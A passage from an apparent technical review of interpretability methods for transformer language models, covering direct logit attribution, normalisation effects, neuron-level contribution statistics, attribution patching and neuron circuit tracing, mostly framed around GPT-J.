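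In the successes, the logit lens showed the forbidden word's probability peaking around layer 26 and then falling, even though the feed-forward layers promoted the word in every late layer. They promoted it most strongly in layer 28, where the two parts together added 8.5 to its logit. Layer 28 probably raised the logits of other words even more, which would lower the forbidden word's probability. Rana's figures are contributions to the forbidden word's raw logit, so many plausible answers may have received much of the same +9.7 increase. Breaking down the logit difference between the forbidden word and the word the model chose into each layer's contribution would show how much of the increase was specific to the forbidden word.

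Rana also replaced the model's state after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with the state from the run without the ban. Up to layer 18, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, it raised the probability by 0.24 after layer 27 and by 0.38 after layer 28. The layer 28 figure was bound to be large because replacing the entire final state reproduces the other run's prediction exactly, so the layer 27 figure is better evidence that the ban acts late at that position. Replacing the output of a single attention layer changed the probability by at most 0.10. Rana didn't replace feed-forward outputs separately, so the finding about feed-forward layers is based only on direct attribution.

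Some of the contrast also follows from the definition of a failure, as Rana acknowledges. A failure is a prompt on which the forbidden word ended up with a high score, so the contributions to that score had to be higher somewhere. The definition doesn't determine where, so it is informative that the difference was in the late layers and mostly in the feed-forward part.

### When models must not repeat an answer

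Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied a task where a correct answer requires suppression. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step the model must recall suitable answers and leave out those it has already given. Yan and Jia kept only cases where all three answers were right, which for Llama was 73% of the countries but only 13–14% of the artists and actors. They then computed how much each attention and feed-forward layer added to the logit of the subject and of each answer, using the final state's scale throughout.

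In the middle layers, attention mostly raised the logit of the subject, such as "France". It promoted the answers only weakly, around layer 25 of 32, and this promotion was clearer for cities than for songs or films. From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward layers promoted all three answers much more strongly than attention did, including any that the model had already given.

From about layer 28, attention lowered the scores of the answers already given, and the feed-forward layers contributed less to those scores. In the last few layers, attention and the feed-forward layers both raised the answers' scores again, especially for answers not yet given. The models therefore left out "Paris" by promoting it along with the other cities and then suppressing it, rather than by failing to recall it.

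A feed-forward layer has no direct access to earlier tokens, so it relies on attention for information about which answers to suppress. To test this, Yan and Jia stopped the last position from attending to the earlier answers. The late feed-forward layers contributed less to answers already given, and more to new ones, when attention was intact than when it was blocked. Blocking attention to the subject showed that the feed-forward layers also used information about the subject to promote the answers.

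A layer curve for "Paris" at the second step would show a long rise and a late dip. Yan and Jia's results suggest that the dip comes from late layers suppressing a correct answer that has already been given, rather than from low confidence in the fact. Plotting the curves for the earlier answer and the next one together makes this visible. Yan and Jia also warn that their method can't distinguish a layer that recalls an answer from one that amplifies what earlier layers have recalled, because both add to the answer's logit in the same way.

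### Neurons that act through the normalisation

Direct attribution can miss neurons that greatly change the target's probability, because such a neuron may contribute almost nothing directly to the logit of the target or any other token. The check on the total can't reveal this problem.

Suppose a neuron adds a long vector at right angles to u(t) for every token t, so all its contributions are zero. The vector still makes the final state longer, which increases σ, the number the normalisation divides by. If σ rises by 25%, logits of 8.0 and 7.0 become 6.4 and 5.6, again leaving out the constants. Between these two tokens, the target's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.69, and over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the whole distribution becomes flatter. The order of the tokens hardly changes, so the neuron makes the model less confident without changing its answer. Direct attribution assigns zero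 to the neuron and makes every other contribution a fifth smaller, so the contributions still add up to the true logit.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small that have unusually long output vectors but very little effect on the differences between logits. Earlier work had named these entropy neurons. They add almost exclusively to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, which the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

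Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons to their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), first letting σ change and then holding it fixed. Holding σ fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons and removed most of the effect for some of them. Direct logit attribution also holds σ fixed, so it misses the part of a neuron's effect that comes from changing σ.

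Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B and two Pythia models. They didn't test GPT-J, but it was trained on the same collection of text as Pythia, a later model family also from EleutherAI. Since so many different models have entropy neurons, it would be surprising if GPT-J had none. The best place to start looking is the last feed-forward layer, layer 28. If its output vector is large but it contributes little to any token of interest, its main effect may be on the model's confidence.

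The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Direct attribution detects these neurons, but their effect is easy to misread. A neuron that promotes all common words will seem to promote " basketball" in particular if that is the only token examined. Subtracting the neuron's effect on the logit of a rival token with similar frequency cancels most of this frequency effect.

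### How large the error is

One way to measure the error is to compare ordinary models with models that have no such normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from GPT-2. They replaced σ with a constant in one normalisation at a time, retraining briefly after each replacement, until every σ was constant. The models got only slightly worse, and GPT-2 XL's loss rose by about 0.03.

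They then compared each attention head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the head's direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final state, normalising again with the new σ, and recording the change in the logit. In ordinary GPT-2 Small, over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the version without normalisation, the difference was zero, as the algebra requires. In a control model with the same amount of retraining but its normalisation intact, the difference was 58%, so the retraining itself did not cause the improvement.

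Direct attribution exactly splits up the logit that the model produced. The 49% is its average error, relative to the effect, in predicting what would happen if a head's output were removed.

The algebra also shows when this error is large. Let C be a component's contribution and L the target's logit without the constant terms, and suppose that removing the component makes σ smaller by a fraction δ. The direct effect is then

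(C − δL) / (1 − δ)

With L = 8, C = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the direct effect is 0.02, so the contribution is five times the direct effect even though σ changed by only 1%. With C = 4 and the same δ, the direct effect is 3.96, and the error is negligible. Small contributions are therefore the least reliable, and the problem gets worse as the raw logit gets further from zero. Baroni and colleagues measured single attention heads and raw logits, which probably accounts for part of the 49%.

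Measuring against a rival token reduces the error because L is then the difference between two logits, which is usually much smaller. If the difference is 1 and the component contributes 0.1 to it, the direct effect with the same δ is 0.09. The signs of large effects may also be fairly reliable. *Shared relations, specific choices* found that its main effects, positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2, kept their signs when the final scale was frozen.

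Experiments on the models without normalisation also confirmed how entropy neurons work. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how spread out they are, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons only partly explains the difference.

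GPT-J is not among these retrained models, and the size of the error in GPT-2's attention heads doesn't carry over to GPT-J's feed-forward layers. A whole feed-forward layer usually adds a longer vector than a single head does, so it can change σ more, but its contribution may also be larger. One can measure the error directly on the vectors that direct attribution has already saved, without running the model again. For each feed-forward layer, one subtracts m(l) from the final state, recomputes σ, and calculates the new logits of the target and the rival. If a layer's contribution and its direct effect are close, reporting the contribution is enough. If they differ in sign or by a large factor, the layer acts mainly through the scale, and a plot should show both numbers.

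## Splitting a layer into neurons: maximum, minimum and mean contributions

In a feed-forward layer, neurons that strongly promote the chosen token can cancel out neurons that strongly suppress it, so the layer's total contribution may not reveal either group. Finding them requires looking at each of the layer's 16,384 neurons individually. That is too many values to read for each of 28 layers, so researchers usually plot the maximum, minimum and mean.

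### The score of one neuron

A neuron's score for a target token is its coefficient cᵢ times the dot product of its vector vᵢ with the token's output vector. With GPT-J's final normalisation included, this becomes

score of neuron i = cᵢ × (u(t) · vᵢ) / σ

As before, u(t) is the token's output vector adjusted for the normalisation, and σ is the standard deviation of the final state. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) uses the same product of activation and projected output vector.

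Computing the scores requires saving the 16,384 numbers that enter each feed-forward layer's second matrix at the last position. The dot products u(t) · vᵢ depend only on the weights, so they can be computed once per target token and reused for every prompt. A layer's neuron scores and its bias's contribution should add up to the layer's contribution from direct attribution. If they don't, the code may have saved the numbers before GELU instead of after it.

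Comparing the target with a rival matters at least as much for neurons as for whole layers, because many neurons favour a whole category of tokens. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) reports a neuron in layer 30 of GPT-2 large whose top tokens include Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland. This neuron would get a high score for " Chile" even on prompts where the answer is Finland.

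GPT-J has neurons like this too. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) connected text-only models to an image encoder through a single linear layer and looked for neurons that turn image content into related words. One GPT-J neuron, labelled unit 9058 in layer 12, is most active on images containing water and promotes words such as "swim", "fishes" and "Aqua". The paper ranked neurons by a gradient-based score for one chosen logit. A gradient also counts effects that pass through later layers, so this ranking can differ from one based on direct scores.

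### What the maximum, minimum and mean measure

The maximum score in a layer identifies its strongest promoter of the target token, and the minimum identifies its strongest suppressor. The mean times the number of neurons gives their net push, which is the layer's contribution apart from its bias. Two invented layers of ten neurons show how far these can diverge:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
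| Scores | +6, −5, eight zeros | ten of +0.5 |
| Maximum | +6 | +0.5 |
| Minimum | −5 | +0.5 |
| Mean | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Net push | +1 | +5 |

Layer A's maximum is twelve times layer B's, but layer B raises the token's logit five times as much. A plot of maxima would therefore peak at A, while a plot of means would peak at B. The maximum is still useful for finding a neuron to edit or switch off. Removing the strongest promoter from A changes the layer's net contribution from +1 to −5, while removing any one neuron from B only lowers it from +5 to +4.5.

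Multiplying each layer's mean by the layer's neuron count, 16,384, and summing over the 28 layers gives the feed-forward neurons' total contribution to the logit. Summing the maxima or the minima across layers doesn't give a quantity that the model computes.

In a real layer, however, the mean is tiny. If the contributions of the neurons in one GPT-J layer sum to +4, their mean is 0.00024. On a plot that also shows a maximum of 3, this mean looks like zero, and a reader could easily conclude that the layer does nothing, so plotting the sum is better.

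The maximum also depends on how many neurons it covers. If scores were normally distributed, the largest of ten would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 16,384 about 4. So the maximum over all 16,384 neurons in a GPT-J layer would be higher than the maximum over ten of them, even if no neuron had any special connection to the target.

### Promotion and elimination in GPT-2 and WikiLM

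Geva and colleagues published the main plot of these three statistics in 2022. They ran 2,000 random examples from the validation set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, through a 24-layer GPT-2 and the 16-layer Wikipedia model mentioned earlier, which they call WikiLM. Both models have 4,096 neurons per layer.

In each layer they kept only the ten neurons with the largest |cᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖, the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient times the length of its vector, and called these neurons dominant. These neurons add the longest vectors to the residual stream, regardless of which tokens those vectors promote.

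They then looked at two kinds of event, reading a provisional prediction at each layer much as the logit lens does. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays until the last layer. In an elimination event, a layer knocks the leading token out of first place; they used the largest drop in each example. For every event they took the maximum, mean and minimum score over the ten dominant neurons, and averaged each over all events of that kind:

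| Model | Event | Number of events | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Token rises to the top | 1,579 | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Token loses the top place | 1,996 | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Token rises to the top | 1,184 | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Token loses the top place | 1,909 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Ten random neurons from the same layers had far smaller scores. In GPT-2, their maximum averaged 0.2 for rising tokens and 0.1 for falling ones.

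Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. When a token rises, a few neurons promote it strongly, and by more than any neuron suppresses it. When a token loses first place, its largest positive and negative contributions are similar in size and the mean contribution is near zero, which suggests that other tokens overtake it without the layer suppressing it.

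Some of this follows from how the events were chosen, since a token that has just risen to first place will usually have high scores. The near-zero mean for falling tokens is more informative, because one might have expected it to be clearly negative. The evidence is much stronger in GPT-2 than in WikiLM. Multiplying the means by ten gives the dominant neurons in GPT-2 a net push of 13 on rising tokens and 1 on falling ones. In WikiLM, their net push on rising tokens is below 0.1, so the case for promotion there depends almost entirely on the maximum. In this respect, WikiLM looks more like layer A than layer B.

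The scores leave out the final normalisation, so GPT-2's score of 8.5 doesn't mean that a neuron raised a logit by 8.5. WikiLM doesn't normalise after its feed-forward updates, so scores from the two models aren't on the same scale. Geva and colleagues checked whether normalising a neuron's vector changes which tokens it favours. In GPT-2, the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with roughly 0% for random vectors. This supports their interpretation of which tokens the neurons promote, but it doesn't show how large the scores would be with normalisation.

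### The layer curves and the split at the end

For their layer curves, Geva and colleagues computed the three statistics for the token ranked first just before each feed-forward update. In both GPT-2 and WikiLM, the mean was at or above zero through most of the network, with the maximum and minimum on either side. The maximum had prominent peaks in layers 3 to 5 of GPT-2 and layers 4 to 11 of WikiLM.

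The curves spread far apart in the last layers (23 and 24 in GPT-2, 14 to 16 in WikiLM). The minimum became strongly negative, so some dominant neurons were heavily suppressing the leading token.

To find out which neurons caused this, Geva and colleagues grouped each model's neuron vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction and checked which clusters produced extreme scores, beyond ±10 in GPT-2 or ±5 in WikiLM. A few clusters, containing 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons (about 1,700) and 1.1% of WikiLM's, accounted for the split. Some of these neurons are in the upper layers and promote generally unlikely tokens, such as rare words. Others are spread over all layers and promote common tokens, such as stopwords.

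Both groups are active mostly when the input has three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. By the last layers the model's top predictions are often already fixed, and Geva and colleagues suggest that the neurons promoting unlikely tokens leave them unchanged. Some of these neurons may be the token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues later described. Either way, a deep trough in the minimum at the end of the network may have little to do with the plotted token.

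Saturation events exclude the last layer, so the table of events doesn't cover it. In a separate count over 10,000 examples, 34% of GPT-2's predictions needed all 24 layers, while 15% of WikiLM's needed all 16. The finding about promotion in GPT-2 therefore leaves out the many predictions that needed the last layer, where suppression looks strongest.

### Making the same plot for GPT-J

No one seems to have published this plot for GPT-J. It is straightforward to make, but copying Geva and colleagues' choices would give a curve that is hard to interpret.

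The ten dominant neurons were 0.24% of a layer in the original models. They typically accounted for about 5% of the sum of |cᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖ over all the layer's neurons, and over 10% in a few layers. The other 4,086 neurons could have pushed a falling token down without affecting the published figures. In GPT-J, ten neurons are only 0.06% of a layer, and matching the original share would take 40. There is little reason to select a subset, since each of the 16,384 scores takes only one multiplication once the static dot products are available.

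The token their curve measures also changes from layer to layer, because the curve follows whichever token is in the lead. *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool that lists the ten dominant neurons in each layer for a single prompt. In its trace of GPT-2 on a prompt ending in "book is for", the leading token was first "example", then "the", then "sale" and finally "beginners". A curve of the leading token's scores would mix all four, so an early peak and a late trough might belong to different tokens. For GPT-J, the target token should stay the same across all 28 layers.

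LM-Debugger supports GPT-2 models, and other models need a few local changes to the code. It also lets users set a neuron's coefficient by hand. After "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Turning on two neurons whose vectors favour software-related words changed these to "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". The tool turns on a neuron by giving it the coefficient of the layer's most dominant neuron, so the example shows the effect of those vectors at high strength, not how much they affect predictions on ordinary prompts.

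### Ranking neurons by size or by log-probability

Yu and Ananiadou tested whether the neurons with the largest updates are the ones an answer depends on. They compared eight ways of ranking feed-forward neurons on factual questions about languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. They used 1,350 sentences with GPT-2 large and 3,141 with Llama-7B, and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. For each sentence they set the parameters of the ten highest-ranked neurons in the whole model to zero and ran it again. The table shows the average probability of the right answer:

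| Ranking used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Coefficient divided by the answer's rank in the neuron's token list | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| The answer's rank alone | 5.8% | 18.1% |
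| Length of the neuron's vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size: coefficient times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Coefficient alone | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Ranking neurons by size, as Geva and colleagues did, selected neurons whose removal made the right answer slightly more likely. This isn't surprising, because size doesn't depend on which token is the answer, and the largest updates may favour its competitors. Size is a reasonable choice for describing how a layer changes the prediction overall, which is what Geva and colleagues wanted to do. But the strongest promoter of a particular token may well be outside a layer's ten dominant neurons, and the maximum over those ten would then miss it.

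Ranking by log-probability increase worked best. It compares the answer's log-probability with and without the neuron's output, reading both from the residual stream at that layer:

log p(t | h + a + cᵢvᵢ) − log p(t | h + a)

Here h is the state entering the layer and a is the attention output. Leaving normalisation aside, a little algebra turns this into

s(t) − log [p(1)e^s(1) + p(2)e^s(2) + …]

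where s(j) is the neuron's score for token j and p(j) is that token's probability without the neuron. So the measure starts from the ordinary score and subtracts a kind of average of the neuron's scores for all tokens, in which likely tokens count most. A neuron that raises every likely token equally gets no credit.

Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first token's logit and 1 to each of the others raises this probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6 and 4 also raises it to 0.20, even though the first token's raw score is twice as high. Doubling the first neuron's coefficient adds 6 and 2, which raises the probability to 0.64.

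The measure most like direct attribution, the log-probability from the neuron's output alone, came close to the best result. The plain score was not among the eight measures. A score against a rival, or against the average over the vocabulary, would remove part of what all tokens share, so it would probably find many of the same neurons. Such scores also add up exactly, while log-probability increases add up only approximately. In early layers, those increases also depend on reading a prediction from a state that may not yet be in the output format.

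The choice between probability and log-probability affects which layers the top-ranked neurons come from. In Llama-7B, they came from layers 24 to 32 when ranked by probability increase, and from layers 18 to 32 under the two log-probability rankings. Yu and Ananiadou explain this by following the straight line from the model's first state to its last in 60 steps. The answer's log-probability rose roughly steadily over the first 40 steps, while its probability rose mostly over the last 20. As with whole layers, early promotion barely changes the probability. *NEAT* (2025), a later method for finding neurons linked to concepts, uses log-probability increase and most of these alternatives as baselines.

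### How much the neurons cancel

Yu and Ananiadou also added up the log-probability increases of all the feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B. For questions about languages, the positive values summed to 77.4, but the total over all neurons was only 2.5, so the negative values must have summed to about −75. The other five kinds of question gave positive sums between 69 and 91 and totals between 2.8 and 6.5. Suppression cancels most of the promotion, and neither the maximum nor the mean shows how much of each there is. A GPT-J plot could show this by giving each layer's sum of positive scores and sum of negative scores, both of which can be added across layers.

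With this much cancellation, it makes no sense to say what share of the total a set of neurons explains. The top 100 feed-forward neurons for language questions summed to 6.4, more than 250% of the total. The top neurons are still important. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the top 100 feed-forward neurons and the top 200 attention neurons (similar units inside attention heads), the probability of Llama-7B's right answers fell by 99.6%, compared with 0.14% when they removed the same number of random neurons.

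Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the log-probability ranking to GPT-J in *ACE*, a method for editing facts that a model has to combine, such as the country where an athlete's sport originated. Their count of the neurons in each layer that directly promote the answer is the closest published counterpart to a neuron-level layer curve for GPT-J. The count was highest in the middle-to-late layers and dropped abruptly in the last ones. The ranking does find neurons that GPT-J needs, since setting the top 1% to zero reduced accuracy on related facts by over 90%, compared with 9.5% for a random 1%.

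The layer numbers in *ACE* are less reliable. It puts the main layers that promote the answer at 28, 29 and 30, although GPT-J has only 28 layers. For facts about languages and sports teams, it lists the same nine layers, in the same order, as the most important feed-forward layers and as the most important attention layers. A copying mistake seems more likely than a coincidence. The general shape of the count may still be right, but the exact layers need measuring again.

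### Reading a neuron's vector as words

A high score for " basketball" doesn't show what else the neuron promotes. The tokens its vector ranks highest give some idea, but many neurons mix several unrelated concepts, so the list may be a jumble or show only the strongest concept.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose a way to separate these concepts using only the model's weights. They observed that neurons with one clear concept have a few tokens that stand far out from the rest, a pattern measured by a statistic called kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's vector and turns it towards a nearby direction with higher kurtosis. It then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times for each vector. Each direction it finds, called a vocabulary channel, ideally stands for one concept.

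They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To check the channels of output vectors, they had the model generate text from a neuron's vector before and after removing one channel. The share of words belonging to that channel fell by 87% to 90%. When they removed a different channel from the same neuron, the share rose by 14% to 24%. Channels of the vectors that neurons read from also helped predict when a neuron becomes active. Descriptions based on them passed a test of this for 46% to 71% of channels, compared with 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for random ones.

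When a neuron is active, it adds all its output channels at once. A neuron might respond to something unrelated to Michael Jordan and still raise the logit of " basketball", because one of its channels promotes sports-related tokens. A high score therefore shows that the neuron promoted the token on this prompt, but not that it responded to anything relevant. Avrahamy and colleagues say their method also works for feed-forward layers with a single input matrix, like GPT-J's, but they didn't test GPT-J itself.

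### Neurons that erase or preserve what is already there

Some scores depend mainly on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compared the vector each feed-forward neuron reads with (kᵢ in the earlier formula) to the vector every neuron writes, in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. In most layers, the write vectors aligned best with read vectors in the same layer, not in the next few layers as Kearney had expected. Many neurons' own read and write vectors were also aligned.

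Kearney calls a neuron a preserve neuron if it writes in the direction it reads, which strengthens what it detects, and an erase neuron if it writes in the opposite direction, which cancels it. The suggested explanation is that the residual stream has limited room, so the model has to clear out information that is no longer useful and protect the rest from interference.

Kearney then examined how a few of these neurons behave on ordinary text. Erase neurons narrowed the range of values along their direction and moved those values closer to zero, while preserve neurons widened the range. With a preserve neuron in place, the layer's output along that direction correlated closely with the value already there, but without the neuron the correlation disappeared or reversed. All of these examples come from one early layer of GPT-2, and the only evidence for GPT-J is that the vectors align.

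Erase and preserve neurons affect how to interpret a layer's maximum and minimum contributions. Suppose earlier layers have added 4 to the logit of " basketball" along some direction, and an erase neuron in layer 21 responds by contributing −3. This neuron may well be the strongest suppressor in the layer, even though its contribution reflects no evidence against basketball. It would contribute almost nothing on a prompt where earlier layers had written nothing along that direction. Similarly, the strongest promoter may be a preserve neuron amplifying an answer that earlier layers recalled.

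One can check for this in GPT-J by computing the cosine similarity between the two vectors of each high-scoring neuron. The reading vector acts on the normalised state, so one should first multiply it by the scale of that layer's normalisation. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so a similarity of 0.4, the cutoff in Kearney's plots, is very unlikely to arise by chance.

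*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined 12 newer models from families including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The median similarity was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers, so late neurons tended to remove what they detected. These models have gated neurons, which read with two vectors instead of one and can either add or subtract their output vector, so the result may not apply to GPT-J. If it does, some of the negative scores in GPT-J's late layers come from neurons that remove what they detect, and would appear for many target tokens. GPT-J's weights alone are enough to check whether it has the same pattern.

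### Other statistics with the same names

Plots often use the labels "max" and "mean" for statistics over token positions or prompts:

| Statistic | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Maximum over neurons | The strongest promoter in a layer on one prompt |
| Maximum over token positions | The strongest value anywhere in the prompt |
| Mean over neurons | The layer's net push divided by its number of neurons |
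| Mean over prompts | The typical value for a set of prompts |

Avrahamy and colleagues record each neuron's maximum activation over the positions in a sentence to check whether anything in the sentence activates the neuron. Hase and colleagues take the maximum restoration effect over positions. Direct contributions to the next token exist only at the last position, so a maximum over positions makes no sense for them. Causal tracing curves usually show a mean over prompts, which is unrelated to the mean over neurons.

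Many plots combine two of these statistics, and the order in which they are applied can change the result. Suppose one neuron scores 4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and another neuron does the reverse. Taking the maximum on each prompt and then averaging gives 4, even though neither neuron scores 4 on both prompts. Averaging each neuron over the prompts and then taking the maximum gives 2. Geva and colleagues took the maximum first, so their 8.5 for GPT-2 doesn't imply that any single neuron promotes many different tokens that strongly. A label such as "mean over 500 prompts of the maximum over 16,384 neurons, last position" makes the order clear.

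## Following a contribution through later layers

Direct scores leave out much of what GPT-J's early feed-forward layers do, because later layers use those layers' outputs in their own computations. At the token "Jordan", the early layers affect the logit of " basketball" only through later layers.

Suppose feed-forward layer 5 adds information about Jordan's career to the vector at "Jordan". An attention head in layer 15 copies some of this information to the vector at "of", and feed-forward layer 21 responds to the copy by adding 4 to the logit of " basketball". Direct attribution credits all 4 to layer 21, even if layer 21 would have added nothing without layer 5. Finding layer 5's share requires tracing the contribution back through layer 21 and the attention head.

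### Estimating replacements with a gradient

The obvious way to measure layer 5's total effect is to replace its output with its output on a different prompt, rerun the later layers and see how the score changes. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has six tokens, so GPT-J produces 168 feed-forward outputs while processing it. Replacing them one at a time takes 168 forward passes, which is quick. But those outputs come from 2.75 million neuron activations, and replacing each of those would take 2.75 million passes.

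Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects together. It uses a backward pass, the procedure that finds gradients during training. Starting from the target's score S, the backward pass gives the gradient for every activation a, which is how fast S would change if that activation changed slightly and all later layers responded. Multiplying the gradient by the actual change gives the estimate:

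estimated effect = (a_other − a_original) · ∂S/∂a

Here a_original comes from the prompt under study and a_other from a comparison prompt, such as one about a tennis player whose name has the same number of tokens. S can be the target's logit or the difference between its logit and a rival token's. If a layer promotes " basketball" on the Jordan prompt, replacing its output should lower S, so the estimate is negative.

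Direct attribution is a restricted version of gradient attribution. If the backward pass stopped at the final state and treated σ as a constant, the gradient would be u(t)/σ, and its dot product with a component's output would be that component's direct contribution. The full gradient also includes every path through later layers. It accounts for changes in σ too, so it can detect neurons that act through the normalisation.

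### When a neuron is saturated

A gradient is the slope at one point, so the estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between the two activations. Suppose that layer 10 affects the target only through one neuron in layer 21, and that each unit of this neuron's coefficient adds 1 to the logit. On the original prompt the neuron's input is −5, where GELU is almost flat, and its coefficient is about 0. Replacing layer 10's output raises the input to 3 and the coefficient to 3.0. The table shows this case and its reverse:

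| Change in the neuron's input | True effect on the logit | Estimate from one gradient | Estimate from ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −5 to 3 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| From 3 to −5 | −3.0 | −8.1 | −2.6 |

The one-gradient estimate misses the effect entirely in the first case and is almost three times too large in the second. The last column shows the estimate from integrated gradients, which here averages the slope at ten evenly spaced points along the path. This estimate is much closer but needs ten backward passes.

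Missed effects (false negatives) are a more serious problem than overestimates. Replacing the activations of the highest-ranked neurons exposes any overestimates among them, but a neuron with an estimate near zero never gets checked. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied these false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which run attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, as GPT-J does. They found that attribution patching identified the most important components with much less computation than the alternatives they tested, but missed some for two reasons.

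One was saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and gives "Jordan" 99.97% of its attention because its score is 8 higher than the other token's. If a replacement lowers that score by 10, the attention falls to 12%, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The fix applies to the attention head's own queries and keys, the vectors that determine where it attends. Estimates for earlier feed-forward neurons still use the gradient through the attention weights, so they can be wrong in the same way.

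The other reason was cancellation. If a neuron adds 3.0 to the score directly and subtracts 2.7 through later layers, its total effect is 0.3. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 10% gives 3.0 − 2.97, or 0.03, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues used a correction called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so GradDrop can help find important neurons but can't separate promoters from suppressors.

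One test of GradDrop on Pythia-12B used a prompt pairing Barcelona with Spain and a comparison prompt pairing Beijing with China. Among the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected, one neuron had a direct effect 12.2 times as large as its total effect, and another 5.35 times. A direct score would have greatly overstated the total effect of both. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain that false negative. The first two neurons were unusual, since the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. For a typical neuron at the last position, the direct effect was therefore about the same size as the total effect.

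Kramár and colleagues didn't test gradient-based estimates on whole layers. Nanda expected the estimates to be worse there because replacing a whole layer is a larger change. On a short GPT-J prompt, there is little reason to estimate those effects, since 168 real replacements take little compute. Gradients are more useful for choosing which of the 2.75 million neuron activations to replace.

### Tracing from neuron to neuron

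A large total effect doesn't show which later neurons produced it. Arora and colleagues traced connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with RelP, which takes the gradient through a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant at their values from the original run, and replaces each neuron's activation function with a straight line through zero and the neuron's actual value.

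One backward pass then gives a score for every neuron. The straight line makes RelP exact when a single neuron's input is set to zero, but RelP would still miss the neuron above that goes from −5 to 3. RelP also treats the attention weights as constants, so it leaves out any effect a feed-forward layer has by changing where a later head attends. For example, if layer 5 helps mainly by making "of" attend to "Jordan", RelP would miss most of that layer's contribution.

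Even so, RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all of their comparisons, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten. One task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference when Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to their average activations. When they chose among the coordinates of feed-forward outputs instead of neurons, they needed about 100 times as many coordinates.

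Blocking gradients through the feed-forward layers between two neurons isolates the direct effect of one on the other. Leaving the gradients unblocked gives the total effect. Using direct effects produced better circuits, which are sets of neurons and connections that account for a behaviour. These circuits reproduced over 80% of the preference with 10% of the candidate connections.

They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the activations of the "state" group never changed the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron in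 layer 24 alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

For this case study, Arora and colleagues traced back from the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron could score highly without promoting " Austin" in particular.

### Reversed Attention on GPT-J

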